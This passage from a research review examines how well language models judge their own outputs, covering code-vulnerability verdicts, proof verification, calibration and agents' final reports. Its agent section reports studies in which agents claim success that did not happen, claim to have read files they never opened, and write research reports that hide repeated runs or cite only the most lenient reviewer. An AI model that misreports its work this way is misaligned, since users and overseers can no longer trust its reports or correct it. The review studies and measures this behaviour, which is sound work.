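1. It calls `cache_remove`, which only removes the entry's key from an index. A stale comment beside the call wrongly states that it removes the entry.
2. It lowers the count of references to the entry.
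3. If the count has reached zero, it frees the memory that holds the entry and its name.
4. It writes the entry's name to a log.

The use-after-free error is at step 4, which can read memory that step 3 has freed. The model reported the right type of error but, because of the comment, put it at step 2. A developer who acted on this might move step 2 ahead of step 1, and step 4 would still read freed memory. The comment also misled an LLM judge that reviewed the explanation.

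To see how often correct verdicts rest on wrong findings, two security experts read free-form explanations from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol, Gemma 4 26B and Claude Sonnet 5. The code came from 64 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a patched one. Every known vulnerability was a use-after-free error, but the models named that type in only 3% to 16% of cases. Their verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The models saw only an excerpt of each project, which makes the task harder.

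Hu and colleagues report that about 60% of the correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. Their breakdown by model suggests that this figure applies more to Sonnet 5 than to the other three models. Sonnet 5 cited outside facts, such as known vulnerabilities, in 44% of its responses, and 61% of those claims were wrong. The other models almost never cited outside facts. Claims that the experts couldn't verify from the code appeared in 34% of Sonnet 5's responses and 19% to 28% of the others'. Some of these may be true. For example, Sonnet 5 called a function safe because, by convention, the Linux kernel always passes it a valid pointer.

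In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between models' verdicts and their reasons. They gave ten somewhat older models 114 real vulnerabilities and their patched versions, and asked for a verdict and a root cause. GPT-5 compared each root cause with one that experts had verified. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function but blamed the wrong call, and praised the call that caused the bug as good practice.

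The researchers calculated one F1 score for detection and another for reasoning. On vulnerable code, the reasoning score gives credit only if the verdict and the root cause are both right. Suppose a model flags eight of ten vulnerable functions, five of them for the right reason, and also flags four of the ten patched versions. The detection score counts eight hits, four false alarms and two misses:

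detection F1 = (2 × 8) ÷ (2 × 8 + 4 + 2) = 0.73

For the reasoning score, the three right verdicts with wrong causes become misses:

reasoning F1 = (2 × 5) ÷ (2 × 5 + 4 + 5) = 0.53

For the leading models in the study, including Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, detection F1 was about 60% to 65% and reasoning F1 was about 29% to 50%. Across all ten models, 725 of the 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%) had the wrong root cause. Experts who checked 400 of GPT-5's comparisons disagreed with 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches. If those error rates also apply to the correct verdicts, the true share with a wrong root cause is about 29%.

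The share with wrong causes is probably higher among the vulnerabilities that the models caught, because the 2,394 correct verdicts include patched code that they rightly accepted, where there was no root cause to get wrong. The ten models' verdicts were right only 52.5% of the time, and half of the code was vulnerable, so many of the correct verdicts with wrong causes may have been lucky guesses.

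### Do errors in the findings predict errors in the verdict?

Hu and colleagues also ran VERA's automated checks on structured records from six models and compared the error rates for correct and incorrect verdicts.

| What the check covers | Errors when the verdict was correct | Errors when it was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Variables and operations match the code | 51% | 48% |
| The trace uses only declared paths | 23% | 22% |
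| The trace leaves out no listed operation | 31% | 31% |
| Changes in memory match the operations | 39% | 39% |
| The verdict, assessments and trace agree | 64% | 59% |

They conclude that models are right for the wrong reasons as often as they are wrong, but the table doesn't quite show that. An incorrect verdict must come from a false finding, a missed defect or a bad inference, so a check that caught the errors that mattered should flag incorrect verdicts more often than correct ones. These checks flagged both about equally often, which suggests that many of the errors they catch have little effect on the verdict. For example, leaving a harmless variable out of the record counts as an error.

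The overall rate supports the same conclusion. In one comparison, VERA found an error in at least 91% of the records. This makes it less striking that VERA found one for 98% of the 103 safe functions that all six models wrongly called vulnerable. The results are good evidence that a correct verdict is a poor indicator of whether the record behind it is accurate. They are weaker evidence about how often the central finding is false, which Lu and colleagues measured more directly.

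The finding that an LLM judge missed 87% of the errors VERA caught also calls for caution, because it treats VERA's results as the truth and the judge read free-form explanations instead of the structured records. Some of the misses do look real. In one case, the record shows a pointer being set to null and used in the next step but states that the code has no null-pointer error, and the judge found nothing wrong.

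### Symptoms and causes in code review

Jin and Chen looked at buggy programs that models had correctly rejected and had GPT-4o compare each explanation with labels for the bug's symptom, such as incorrect output or a crash, and its type. The six types included missing logic and wrong values. On the HumanEval programs, GPT-4o's own explanations matched the symptom 98.2% of the time but the type only 59.1%. Across all five models and three sets of programs, matches ranged from 91% to 100% for symptoms and from 38% to 75% for types.

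Part of this gap comes from the labels. Almost any bug can produce incorrect output, so a reviewer can match the symptom without understanding the program. The bug categories are harder to match because they overlap. Explanations matched the label 81% of the time when the bug was missing logic, but much less often when the program had excess logic or used the wrong operator. Models may tend to describe any bug as something missing, which would match only the missing-logic label.

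One finding that Jin and Chen present as naming the wrong cause is arguably correct. A function that counts the digits of a number should keep looping until the number reaches 0, but the buggy version stops at 12. The model pointed to the stopping condition, said the loop should continue until 0, and added that the logic for going through all the digits was missing. A developer who followed this explanation would have fixed the bug, but it counted as a mismatch because it described the bug as missing logic and the official label was "wrong value".

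So 59.1% probably understates how often GPT-4o's explanations would lead a developer to the right line. For practical purposes, a better test would compare the location and suggested repair with the known bug and use the category only as a supplement.

### Naming the error in a proof

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply a more detailed standard to mathematics. They collected 888 model-written proofs and had experts mark the first *fatal error*, which breaks the argument, and any earlier *recoverable errors*, which a small correction would fix. Another model, the verifier, reads a proof, decides whether it is valid and lists the errors it finds.

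A third model, gpt-oss-120b, compares that list with the experts' annotations. (The proof-writing model DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a similar meta-verifier in training.) An error counts as a match only if the verifier names the same step, gives essentially the same reason and makes a claim that the text of the proof supports. The comparison leads to one of four scores:

- **1** if the verdict is right and the verifier finds every relevant error without adding any significant false ones
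- **0.75** if it finds the fatal error but misses a recoverable one or adds minor false ones
- **0.5** if it rightly rejects the proof but misses the fatal error or gives mostly poor reasons
- **0** if the verdict is wrong.

One of the proofs is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of any curve enclosing a given area. Step 9 makes the fatal error of assuming that a shortest curve exists, and step 5 has a harmless sign error in a vector. A verifier that rejected the proof only because of the sign error would get 0.5, even though it had missed the reason the proof fails. One that found the error in step 9 but not the sign error would get 0.75.

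The table shows results for invalid proofs. The last column is the average credit for each correct rejection, calculated as the average score divided by the share of proofs rejected.

| Verifier | Invalid proofs rejected | Average score | Credit per correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73.3% | 55.1% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 50.8% | 0.78 |
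| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 0.92 |

Scoring the reasons as well as the verdict lowered the 11 verifiers' scores on invalid proofs by an average of 12.3 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer invalid proofs than GPT-5.5, but when it rejected one, its reasons were usually good. Perhaps it rejected only proofs with fairly obvious errors.

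These averages don't show how many correct rejections rested on the wrong error. Counting them requires the number of proofs at each score. GPT-5.5 could have averaged 0.75 by finding the fatal error every time but always missing something smaller, or by finding everything half the time and giving the wrong reason the other half.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test, in which the verifier has to name the first wrong step or state that the proof is correct. GPT-5.4 did this correctly for 72.3% of 350 olympiad-style problems and 75.0% of 200 university-level ones. With help from the proof-checking language Lean, the figures rose to 81.4% and 84.5%. No model has to compare explanations, which removes one source of error, but a verifier can name the right step for the wrong reason and still get full credit.

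### How much credit should a wrong reason get?

Scores that combine verdicts and reasons differ mainly in what they give a correct verdict with a wrong reason. Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2025), in *QuiLL*, add the two parts together:

score = 0.6 × verdict + 0.4 × similarity

The verdict counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The similarity compares numerical representations of the model's explanation and a reference explanation. In one test, four models reviewed code from a video parser that used values from a file as array positions without checking their size. Llama 3 8B classified the code as vulnerable but attributed this to unrelated problems. It still scored 0.74, not far below the 0.89 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which identified the actual cause.

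| Scoring method | Right verdict, right reason | Right verdict, wrong reason | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, vulnerable code | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| Kong and colleagues, invalid proofs | 0.75 or 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Safdar and colleagues, video parser | 0.83 and 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.15 |

Another weakness of the similarity measure is that an explanation can contradict the reference explanation and still look similar to it, because both discuss the same variables. GPT-4 wrongly said that the parser was safe and checked its input properly, but its explanation still got a similarity of 0.37, slightly above Llama's 0.35.

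Giving a correct verdict no credit when its reason is wrong makes sense if someone will act on the explanation, for instance to write a patch. Partial credit is more reasonable if an alarm only sends the code to a human expert, who will look for the cause anyway. In either case, it is clearer to report verdict accuracy and the share of correct verdicts with correct reasons as two numbers than to blend them into one score.

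### When more than one reason is valid

All the scores that use a reference explanation face the objection that a model may give a valid reason the reference doesn't contain, since a function can have two real defects and a proof can fail in several places. Lu and colleagues count a root cause as a mismatch if it differs from the reference, even if the model has found another genuine vulnerability. They are more lenient with patched code, where a model that calls the code vulnerable can still get credit if it raises a different concern from the one the patch fixed.

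Mathematical benchmarks have this problem too. Kong and colleagues do not allow the model that compares errors to grade the proof again, so a verifier loses credit for finding a real gap earlier in the proof than the fatal error if the experts overlooked it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) similarly prompts GPT-5.5 to treat the experts' list of errors as correct and complete.

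Lu and colleagues have some evidence that their labels are accurate. Two of the researchers worked out the root causes of 100 vulnerabilities without seeing the reference explanations, and their conclusions agreed with the explanations in every case. This shows that the labelled causes are real, but a vulnerability could still have other causes. The objection makes the 30.3% figure somewhat uncertain, but it doesn't account for cases such as the praise for the call that caused the bug.

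VERA mostly avoids the objection because it compares each claim with the code and needs no reference explanation. The objection applies more to the experts' audit. Hu and colleagues criticise Sonnet 5 for citing a known vulnerability that they describe as a reference-counting defect and not a use-after-free error. But a reference-counting defect can cause a use-after-free error, so the vulnerability could be both.

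Testing a model on both the vulnerable and patched versions of the same code partly solves this problem. A model that has found the defect the patch removes should report it only in the vulnerable version. In Hu and colleagues' audit, the models called both versions vulnerable in 33% to 58% of pairs, which suggests that they were often reacting to something the patch didn't change. Lu and colleagues also required models to identify the correct root cause, and even leading models such as Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 handled both versions correctly in fewer than 30% of pairs.

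A pair can still mislead if both versions contain a second real defect. If researchers can run the code, they could test the model's finding more directly by repairing only what it named and then trying the known attack again. If the attack still worked, the model had not found the cause of that vulnerability, though it may have found a different defect.

### Does consistency predict correctness?

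A consistent output can still contain false findings, as the cache example shows. Inconsistency within an output was a useful warning of a wrong answer in Ovalle and colleagues' multilingual tests, but not in Cao and colleagues' tests on visual puzzles.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) studies a different kind of consistency, between separate calls to the same model. The model first has to produce something with a given property, then judge whether the result has it. In one test, it rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch and later rejected its own list.

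The researchers ran 12 such tests on ten models and 491 concepts, then compared the results with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. They scaled agreement so that 0 was chance and 1 was perfect. Across 440 combinations of model and medical concept, higher agreement went with more mistakes, even after they controlled for accuracy on medical exam questions. The coefficient was 1.116 (p = 0.036), so a 0.1 increase in agreement went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

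The pattern is suggestive, but it depends on differences between only ten models. It also became much weaker when the researchers left out a test of whether a model endorses its own answer when the reasoning behind it is incomplete. A model that readily approves incomplete reasoning will look consistent on that test, and it may also give medical advice that leaves out important warnings. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from a general tendency to say yes.

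Within a single model, agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (coefficient 0.147, p = 0.66). A hospital that had already chosen a model would therefore learn little from these scores about which medical topics to check most.

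## Do agents' final reports match the work they did?

An *agent* is a language model that uses tools to do things such as open files, run commands or change database records. It usually finishes by reporting what it did. Researchers can check this self-assessment more directly than a verdict on a proof or an essay, because the agent's log contains every action it took and the state of the environment afterwards shows what those actions achieved.

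Suppose an agent told to repair a payments function reports that it ran all 40 tests and that the function now handles empty lists. Researchers can check the first claim in the log and the second by calling the function with an empty list. Either claim can be true without the other, so a study that checks only the log measures something different from one that checks only the result.

### Claims of success and the final state

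*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies *false success*, an agent's claim to have completed a task when the state of the environment shows that it did not. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either.

Most of the data comes from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. Advani searched the closing messages of the failed runs for phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot", and classified 616 (35.6%) as false successes, 753 as honest about the failure and 361 as unclear. False successes made up from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

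A human check of 100 runs labelled as false successes confirmed the label for 92. But a run also fails if the agent makes a real change that differs from the one the benchmark expected, so some of the agents' final reports may accurately describe the wrong action.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids having to interpret closing messages. Agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping, then write "success" or "fail" to a database. Tests check whether the apps ended up in the right state. Of the 1,879 runs that failed these tests and had a recorded status, agents had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%).

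That figure describes old models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder). It also leaves out runs that stopped without writing a status, and two agent designs that wrote "success" every time they finished.

A user needs to know how often a claim of success is false, which is different from the share of failed runs that are reported as successes. On AppWorld, the agents in this analysis wrote "success" 2,014 times, and about 71% of those claims were false. On tau2-bench, 8,146 runs succeeded, and another 616 failed but were reported as successes. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false. The rates differ mostly because the AppWorld agents failed far more often.

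False successes made up only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks. The simulated telecom customer could check the result independently, which may have discouraged false claims. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because only one domain had such a customer, and it had only 15 false successes.

### Claims to have read every file

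Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, checked agents' actions instead of their results. They gave 12 models five tasks that involved reviewing 100 to 519 files, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting 240 mathematical proofs. They say an agent *overclaims* when its final response reports work that its log shows it did not do, regardless of the quality of the review.

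A program counted a file as opened if at least one line found only in that file reached the agent or one of its subagents (helper agents that take on part of the work). This standard is lenient because one line of a long file is enough. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the report and judged whether it disclosed that some files were unopened, omitted this, or claimed a full review. Eight repeated judgements were unanimous for 91.1% of the incomplete reviews, so the labels were stable, but they could still be wrong.

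The agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or did not disclose the unopened files. The last three columns of the table give percentages of each model's incomplete runs.

| Model | Runs with unopened files | Admitted the gap | Left it undisclosed | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
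| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
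| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 18% | 9% | 74% |

Each model had 100 runs except Gemini, which refused the three code tasks and had 40.

In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Other reports are misleading but contain no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, but did not mention that it had not opened 85 of them.

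The ranking of models depends on how one treats such omissions. Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, while Fable 5 often did, but about 76% of each model's incomplete reviews were misleading.

These rates may not be typical of agents' everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks large because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. But the tasks were feasible, and the prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped their review.

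The false claims also hid gaps in the reviews. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more (76.8%), partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where the defects were harder to find. But readers of those reports would know about the gap.

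### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined real conversations between developers and coding agents. They call a claim in a work report *unfaithful* if the agent's records contradict it or don't support it. Faithfulness in written reasoning instead concerns what produced an answer.

They began with cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. After comparing the claims with the records, they classified 339 of them. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the task, in three main ways:

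- 110 claimed that the work was complete or correct when a required part was missing or still faulty
- 71 promised behaviour under conditions that the code did not handle
- 56 treated an edit or a limited test as proof that something worked.

Two claims belong to more than one of these groups. In the remaining claims, agents misreported an observation, gave a faulty technical explanation, or credited work to the wrong file, feature or version.

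In one case, an agent had to update a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The tests and the upload were real, but the agent had uploaded to the main repository, while the pull request used a branch in the contributor's own copy. The pull request had therefore not changed, and the user noticed because it still showed conflicts.

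The 69.3% describes false claims that users noticed and agents admitted, so it doesn't measure how often reports are wrong. To estimate that, Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from other sessions. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%) and three or more in 57. The accuracy figures they give for their detector imply that roughly a fifth of individual claims were unfaithful.

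Some of those claims may have been true, because the researchers also counted claims that went beyond the available evidence. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to log their conversations in public repositories, so the rate could differ inside companies. When users challenged a claim, resolving the problem took a median of three user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time.

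### Why LLM judges miss false success

Companies could use an LLM judge to read each log and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on about 300 tau2-bench runs. The best AUROC for separating false successes from real ones was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Only three of the 28 combinations of judge and prompt exceeded 0.60.

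Advani attributes this to judges relying on the same confident closing language that misleads users. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, the three judges analysed rated runs that ended with a claim of success 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs that ended with an admission of failure, whatever the real outcome.

The closing language is probably only part of the problem. Removing the final message improved four of the five judges and raised Sonnet 4.5's AUROC from 0.576 to 0.640. But when Advani removed everything the agent had written, leaving only the user's requests and the tool activity, the best AUROC was only 0.605. The judges were apparently also poor at telling from the actions whether the agent had made the right changes.

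The paper also reports a best AUROC of 0.54 for judges on AppWorld, but this result is a poor measure of their ability. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the test set contained only false successes and admitted failures. The right answer was always no, so a perfect judge would have scored 0.5.

A simple classifier based on words and word pairs did better on tau2-bench, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. Advani also reports that the classifier caught 72% of false successes by flagging 10% of runs, while the best judge caught 13%. That comparison is unfair to the judge, because the precision figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, against roughly 45% in the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes,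 flagging 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes.

Newer models can do much better when they check individual claims. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check agents' work reports against the agents' earlier records. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7% of them. Their detector, which takes the same model through the known types of error, caught 87.0%, and 90.9% of the claims the detector flagged were unfaithful according to the human annotations. One report described a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button, an error that the detector caught and the simple request missed.

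The two studies differ in the model, the question and the kind of work, so they can't show which of these explains their different results. Together they suggest that asking a judge whether a whole task succeeded works poorly, at least with older models.

### Research write-ups

Reports on research are harder to check because every sentence can be accurate while the overall impression is wrong. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) described an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method, which Epoch AI compared with a recent method by human researchers. Adjusted for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

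The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described the agents' methods in detail and presented them as new, although the methods had little effect and drew on existing work that the write-ups barely acknowledged. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue but left out what a reader most needed to know.

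R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes similar selectivity in another experiment. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two research papers and used several AI reviewing tools to improve them. The agents' own reviews never recommended accepting the papers, but their final reports cited the most lenient tool, which had recommended acceptance. Human experts rejected both papers.

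### What developers publish

Developers report some of their own tests in *system cards*, the documents they publish when they release a model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

The technology blog Digital Applied (2026), citing the Fable 5 card, reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest code summaries in 4.6% of test cases, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. This improvement did not carry over to every kind of report. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of 100 runs.

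The same card covers Mythos 5, which Anthropic (2026) describes as another configuration of the same model. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the card's account of 886 real sessions inside the company. Recurring failures included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. These sessions are closer to ordinary use than a benchmark is, but developers choose which tests and cases to publish.

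### Possible causes

An agent might report falsely because it did not check its work, inferred success from a partial test, lost track of earlier failures, or knowingly misreported them. Reviewers can often identify the first two causes from the logs, but the logs are much less informative about the last two.

When an agent fails to check its work, the omission is usually visible in its actions or written reasoning. In a typical false success on AppWorld, the agent repeatedly requested information, then claimed to have completed the task without taking any action that changed anything. On the easiest AppWorld tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. On tau2-bench, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often argued in its written reasoning that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

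A model can also open a file without checking its contents. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and reported that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one with no justification. The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it without checking the version in the file.

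Logs can also show when an agent inferred too much from a partial test. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tested a software plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it froze when the user tried it. The agent ran the test and described its result correctly, but wrongly inferred that the plugin should also start with the real program. The 56 claims that treated an edit or a limited test as proof contain the same kind of error.

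Lost information is harder to identify. Thirteen of the 339 claims misstated which actions the agent had taken or when. The agent may have lost track, but there could be other causes. In the file reviews, all the files together would have fitted in each commercial model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. This makes it less likely that the models had lost access to earlier steps, although a model can overlook information that is still in its context window. Miscounting might explain why Claude Opus 5 claimed to have read all 221 files in one run after opening 175, but it is not a plausible explanation for the run in which Sonnet 5 opened one proof out of 240. Researchers could test whether lost information causes such errors by giving agents a list of the files they had opened when it is time to write their reports.

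Information can also be lost when an agent uses subagents, because the main agent may know only what they report. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's card for Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. When the researchers required six models to use subagents, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the share of all runs with misleading reports fell from about 46% to about 31%.

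The best evidence that agents knowingly misreport their work comes from Epoch AI's experiment. In the transcripts, both agents recognised that repeating the runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well, so it had the information it played down in its write-up. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The hint tests also showed that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its actions.

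Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, a later model, reports that monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception. It also describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more willing to assert claims it knows to be false when a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) asks it to. Stating a known falsehood on request is different from doing so unprompted in a work report.

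Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, because graders often cannot tell whether the agent did the work. They did not test this, but they cite OpenAI's explanation that such graders led an earlier model, o3, to make false claims about its actions. OpenAI has since trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks, yet the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. The explanation fits all four causes, since such rewards could teach a model to skip checks, read too much into a test, ignore earlier failures or conceal them.

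## What makes self-assessments more accurate?

If some rewards teach a model to overstate its work, different rewards might teach it to assess its work accurately. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and correct or check what it writes. Both approaches risk making the findings, verdict and confidence agree with one another without making them true. In the payments review, the model could achieve consistency by changing its verdict to "does not meet", but also by keeping its verdict and deleting the three true findings.

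### Recalibrating the numbers

If a model's 95% findings are right 70% of the time, a program can replace each 95% with 70%. This is *recalibration*. Developers label a set of outputs as right or wrong, then fit a formula that converts stated confidence into corrected confidence. Two common formulas work on the log-odds of a confidence s, which are ln(s ÷ (1 − s)):

Temperature scaling: corrected log-odds = log-odds ÷ T

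Platt scaling: corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b

In the earlier example of twenty findings, the ten at 95% were right 70% of the time and the ten at 60% were right half the time. Temperature scaling with T = 3.5 turns the two confidences into 70% and 53%. Platt scaling has a second parameter, so it can match both groups' accuracy exactly. Neither formula changes the order of the findings if T and a are positive. The AUROC therefore stays at 0.60, and the three wrong findings originally at 95% still have the same confidence as the seven right ones.

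The available labels often come from a different kind of task. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a formula fitted in one domain works in another. Thirteen LLM judges stated how likely another model's answers were to be right in eight domains, including maths, coding and summarisation. The study covered 1,176 transfers from one domain to another, across all judges and two sets of answers. The table shows the main results, from 448 transfers with eight small judges.

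| Formula | Source of the labels | Average change in Brier score | Transfers with a worse Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | Old domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature | Old domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | All domains except the new one | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt | 16 answers from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 answers from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Sixteen labels from the new domain therefore helped more than a larger set from elsewhere. The gains look large partly because the judges started with an average Brier score of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by stating 50% every time. Almost any formula that pulled their confidence towards 50% would have helped.

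Platt scaling probably transferred badly because b can shift every confidence to fit the accuracy in the old domain. In about a fifth of the fits, a was below 0.01, so the formula gave nearly the same number for every answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only large commercial judge in the study, Platt scaling from another domain worsened the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while 16 local labels improved it by the same amount.

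The gap in a model's accuracy between two domains was only weakly related to how well Platt scaling transferred between them (a correlation of 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero). Similar accuracy doesn't ensure that a formula will transfer, because calibration can still differ. Suppose a judge states 25% confidence in half of the answers and 75% in the other half. In one domain, those answers are right 25% and 75% of the time, while in another they are right 75% and 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% in both domains, but the judge is perfectly calibrated in the first and off by 50 points in the second.

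Activation steering can make a similar correction inside the model, though only for people with access to its activations.

### Accepting confident verdicts and escalating the rest

A team can also accept a cheap judge's verdicts when they are confident and send the other cases to a stronger judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability for each option but no explanation. The highest probability was treated as JEV's confidence. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgements, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra, the stronger judge.

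The system escalated 31% of 1,610 pairs of answers, using a threshold fixed in advance. It was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. The saving fell to about a quarter on harder material, in a live test on 570 pairs from two new sources. JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6 on those pairs, and the system had to escalate 74% of them to match GPT-6's accuracy.

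Setting the threshold requires local labels and a safety margin. When Li and colleagues chose the threshold that looked best on about 100 labelled pairs, they ran a roughly 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Using a cautious estimate of accuracy to choose it cut that risk to about 5%.

These results measure accuracy against benchmark labels, not just agreement between two judges. The system's weakness is that it never escalates confident mistakes. JEV's confidence was a poorer guide to its errors when the wrong answer was written in a more elaborate style. When judges had to assess prose without a reference answer, every LLM judge tested performed close to chance but was still confident, so escalation would have achieved little.

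JEV also doesn't write findings, so a developer who needs to know what is wrong with the code has to ask another model, whose explanation may not match JEV's verdict.

### Running the reviewer's proposed fix

Running code can directly test a model's verdict on it. Jin and Chen built a filter for cases where a model rejects a program and proposes a fix. The filter runs the original and the fixed version on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the specification.

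| Original program | Fixed version | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept, because the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accept, because the fix broke working code |
| Fails | Passes | Reject |
| Fails | Fails | Go back to the benchmark's tests and ask the model again, up to twice; keep the rejection if this settles nothing |

With the longest of the three prompts, GPT-4o's false rejection rate on MBPP fell from 88.7% to 40.0%, while its false acceptance rate rose from 0% to 0.4%. The set has about 510 correct and 510 buggy programs, so the filter led GPT-4o to accept roughly 250 more correct programs and about two more buggy ones. Across five models, the average false rejection rate on MBPP fell from 69.0% to 28.9%. On QuixBugs, a small benchmark with shallow tests, the false acceptance rate rose by 2.5 percentage points for four of the five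 models.

It isn't clear how much the proposed fix contributes. The correct programs are the benchmark's own reference solutions, so running the benchmark's tests alone should have cleared nearly all of them. The remaining false rejections probably come from faulty extra tests or from responses without a usable fix. Teams can't expect the same improvement without good tests, which may be all they need.

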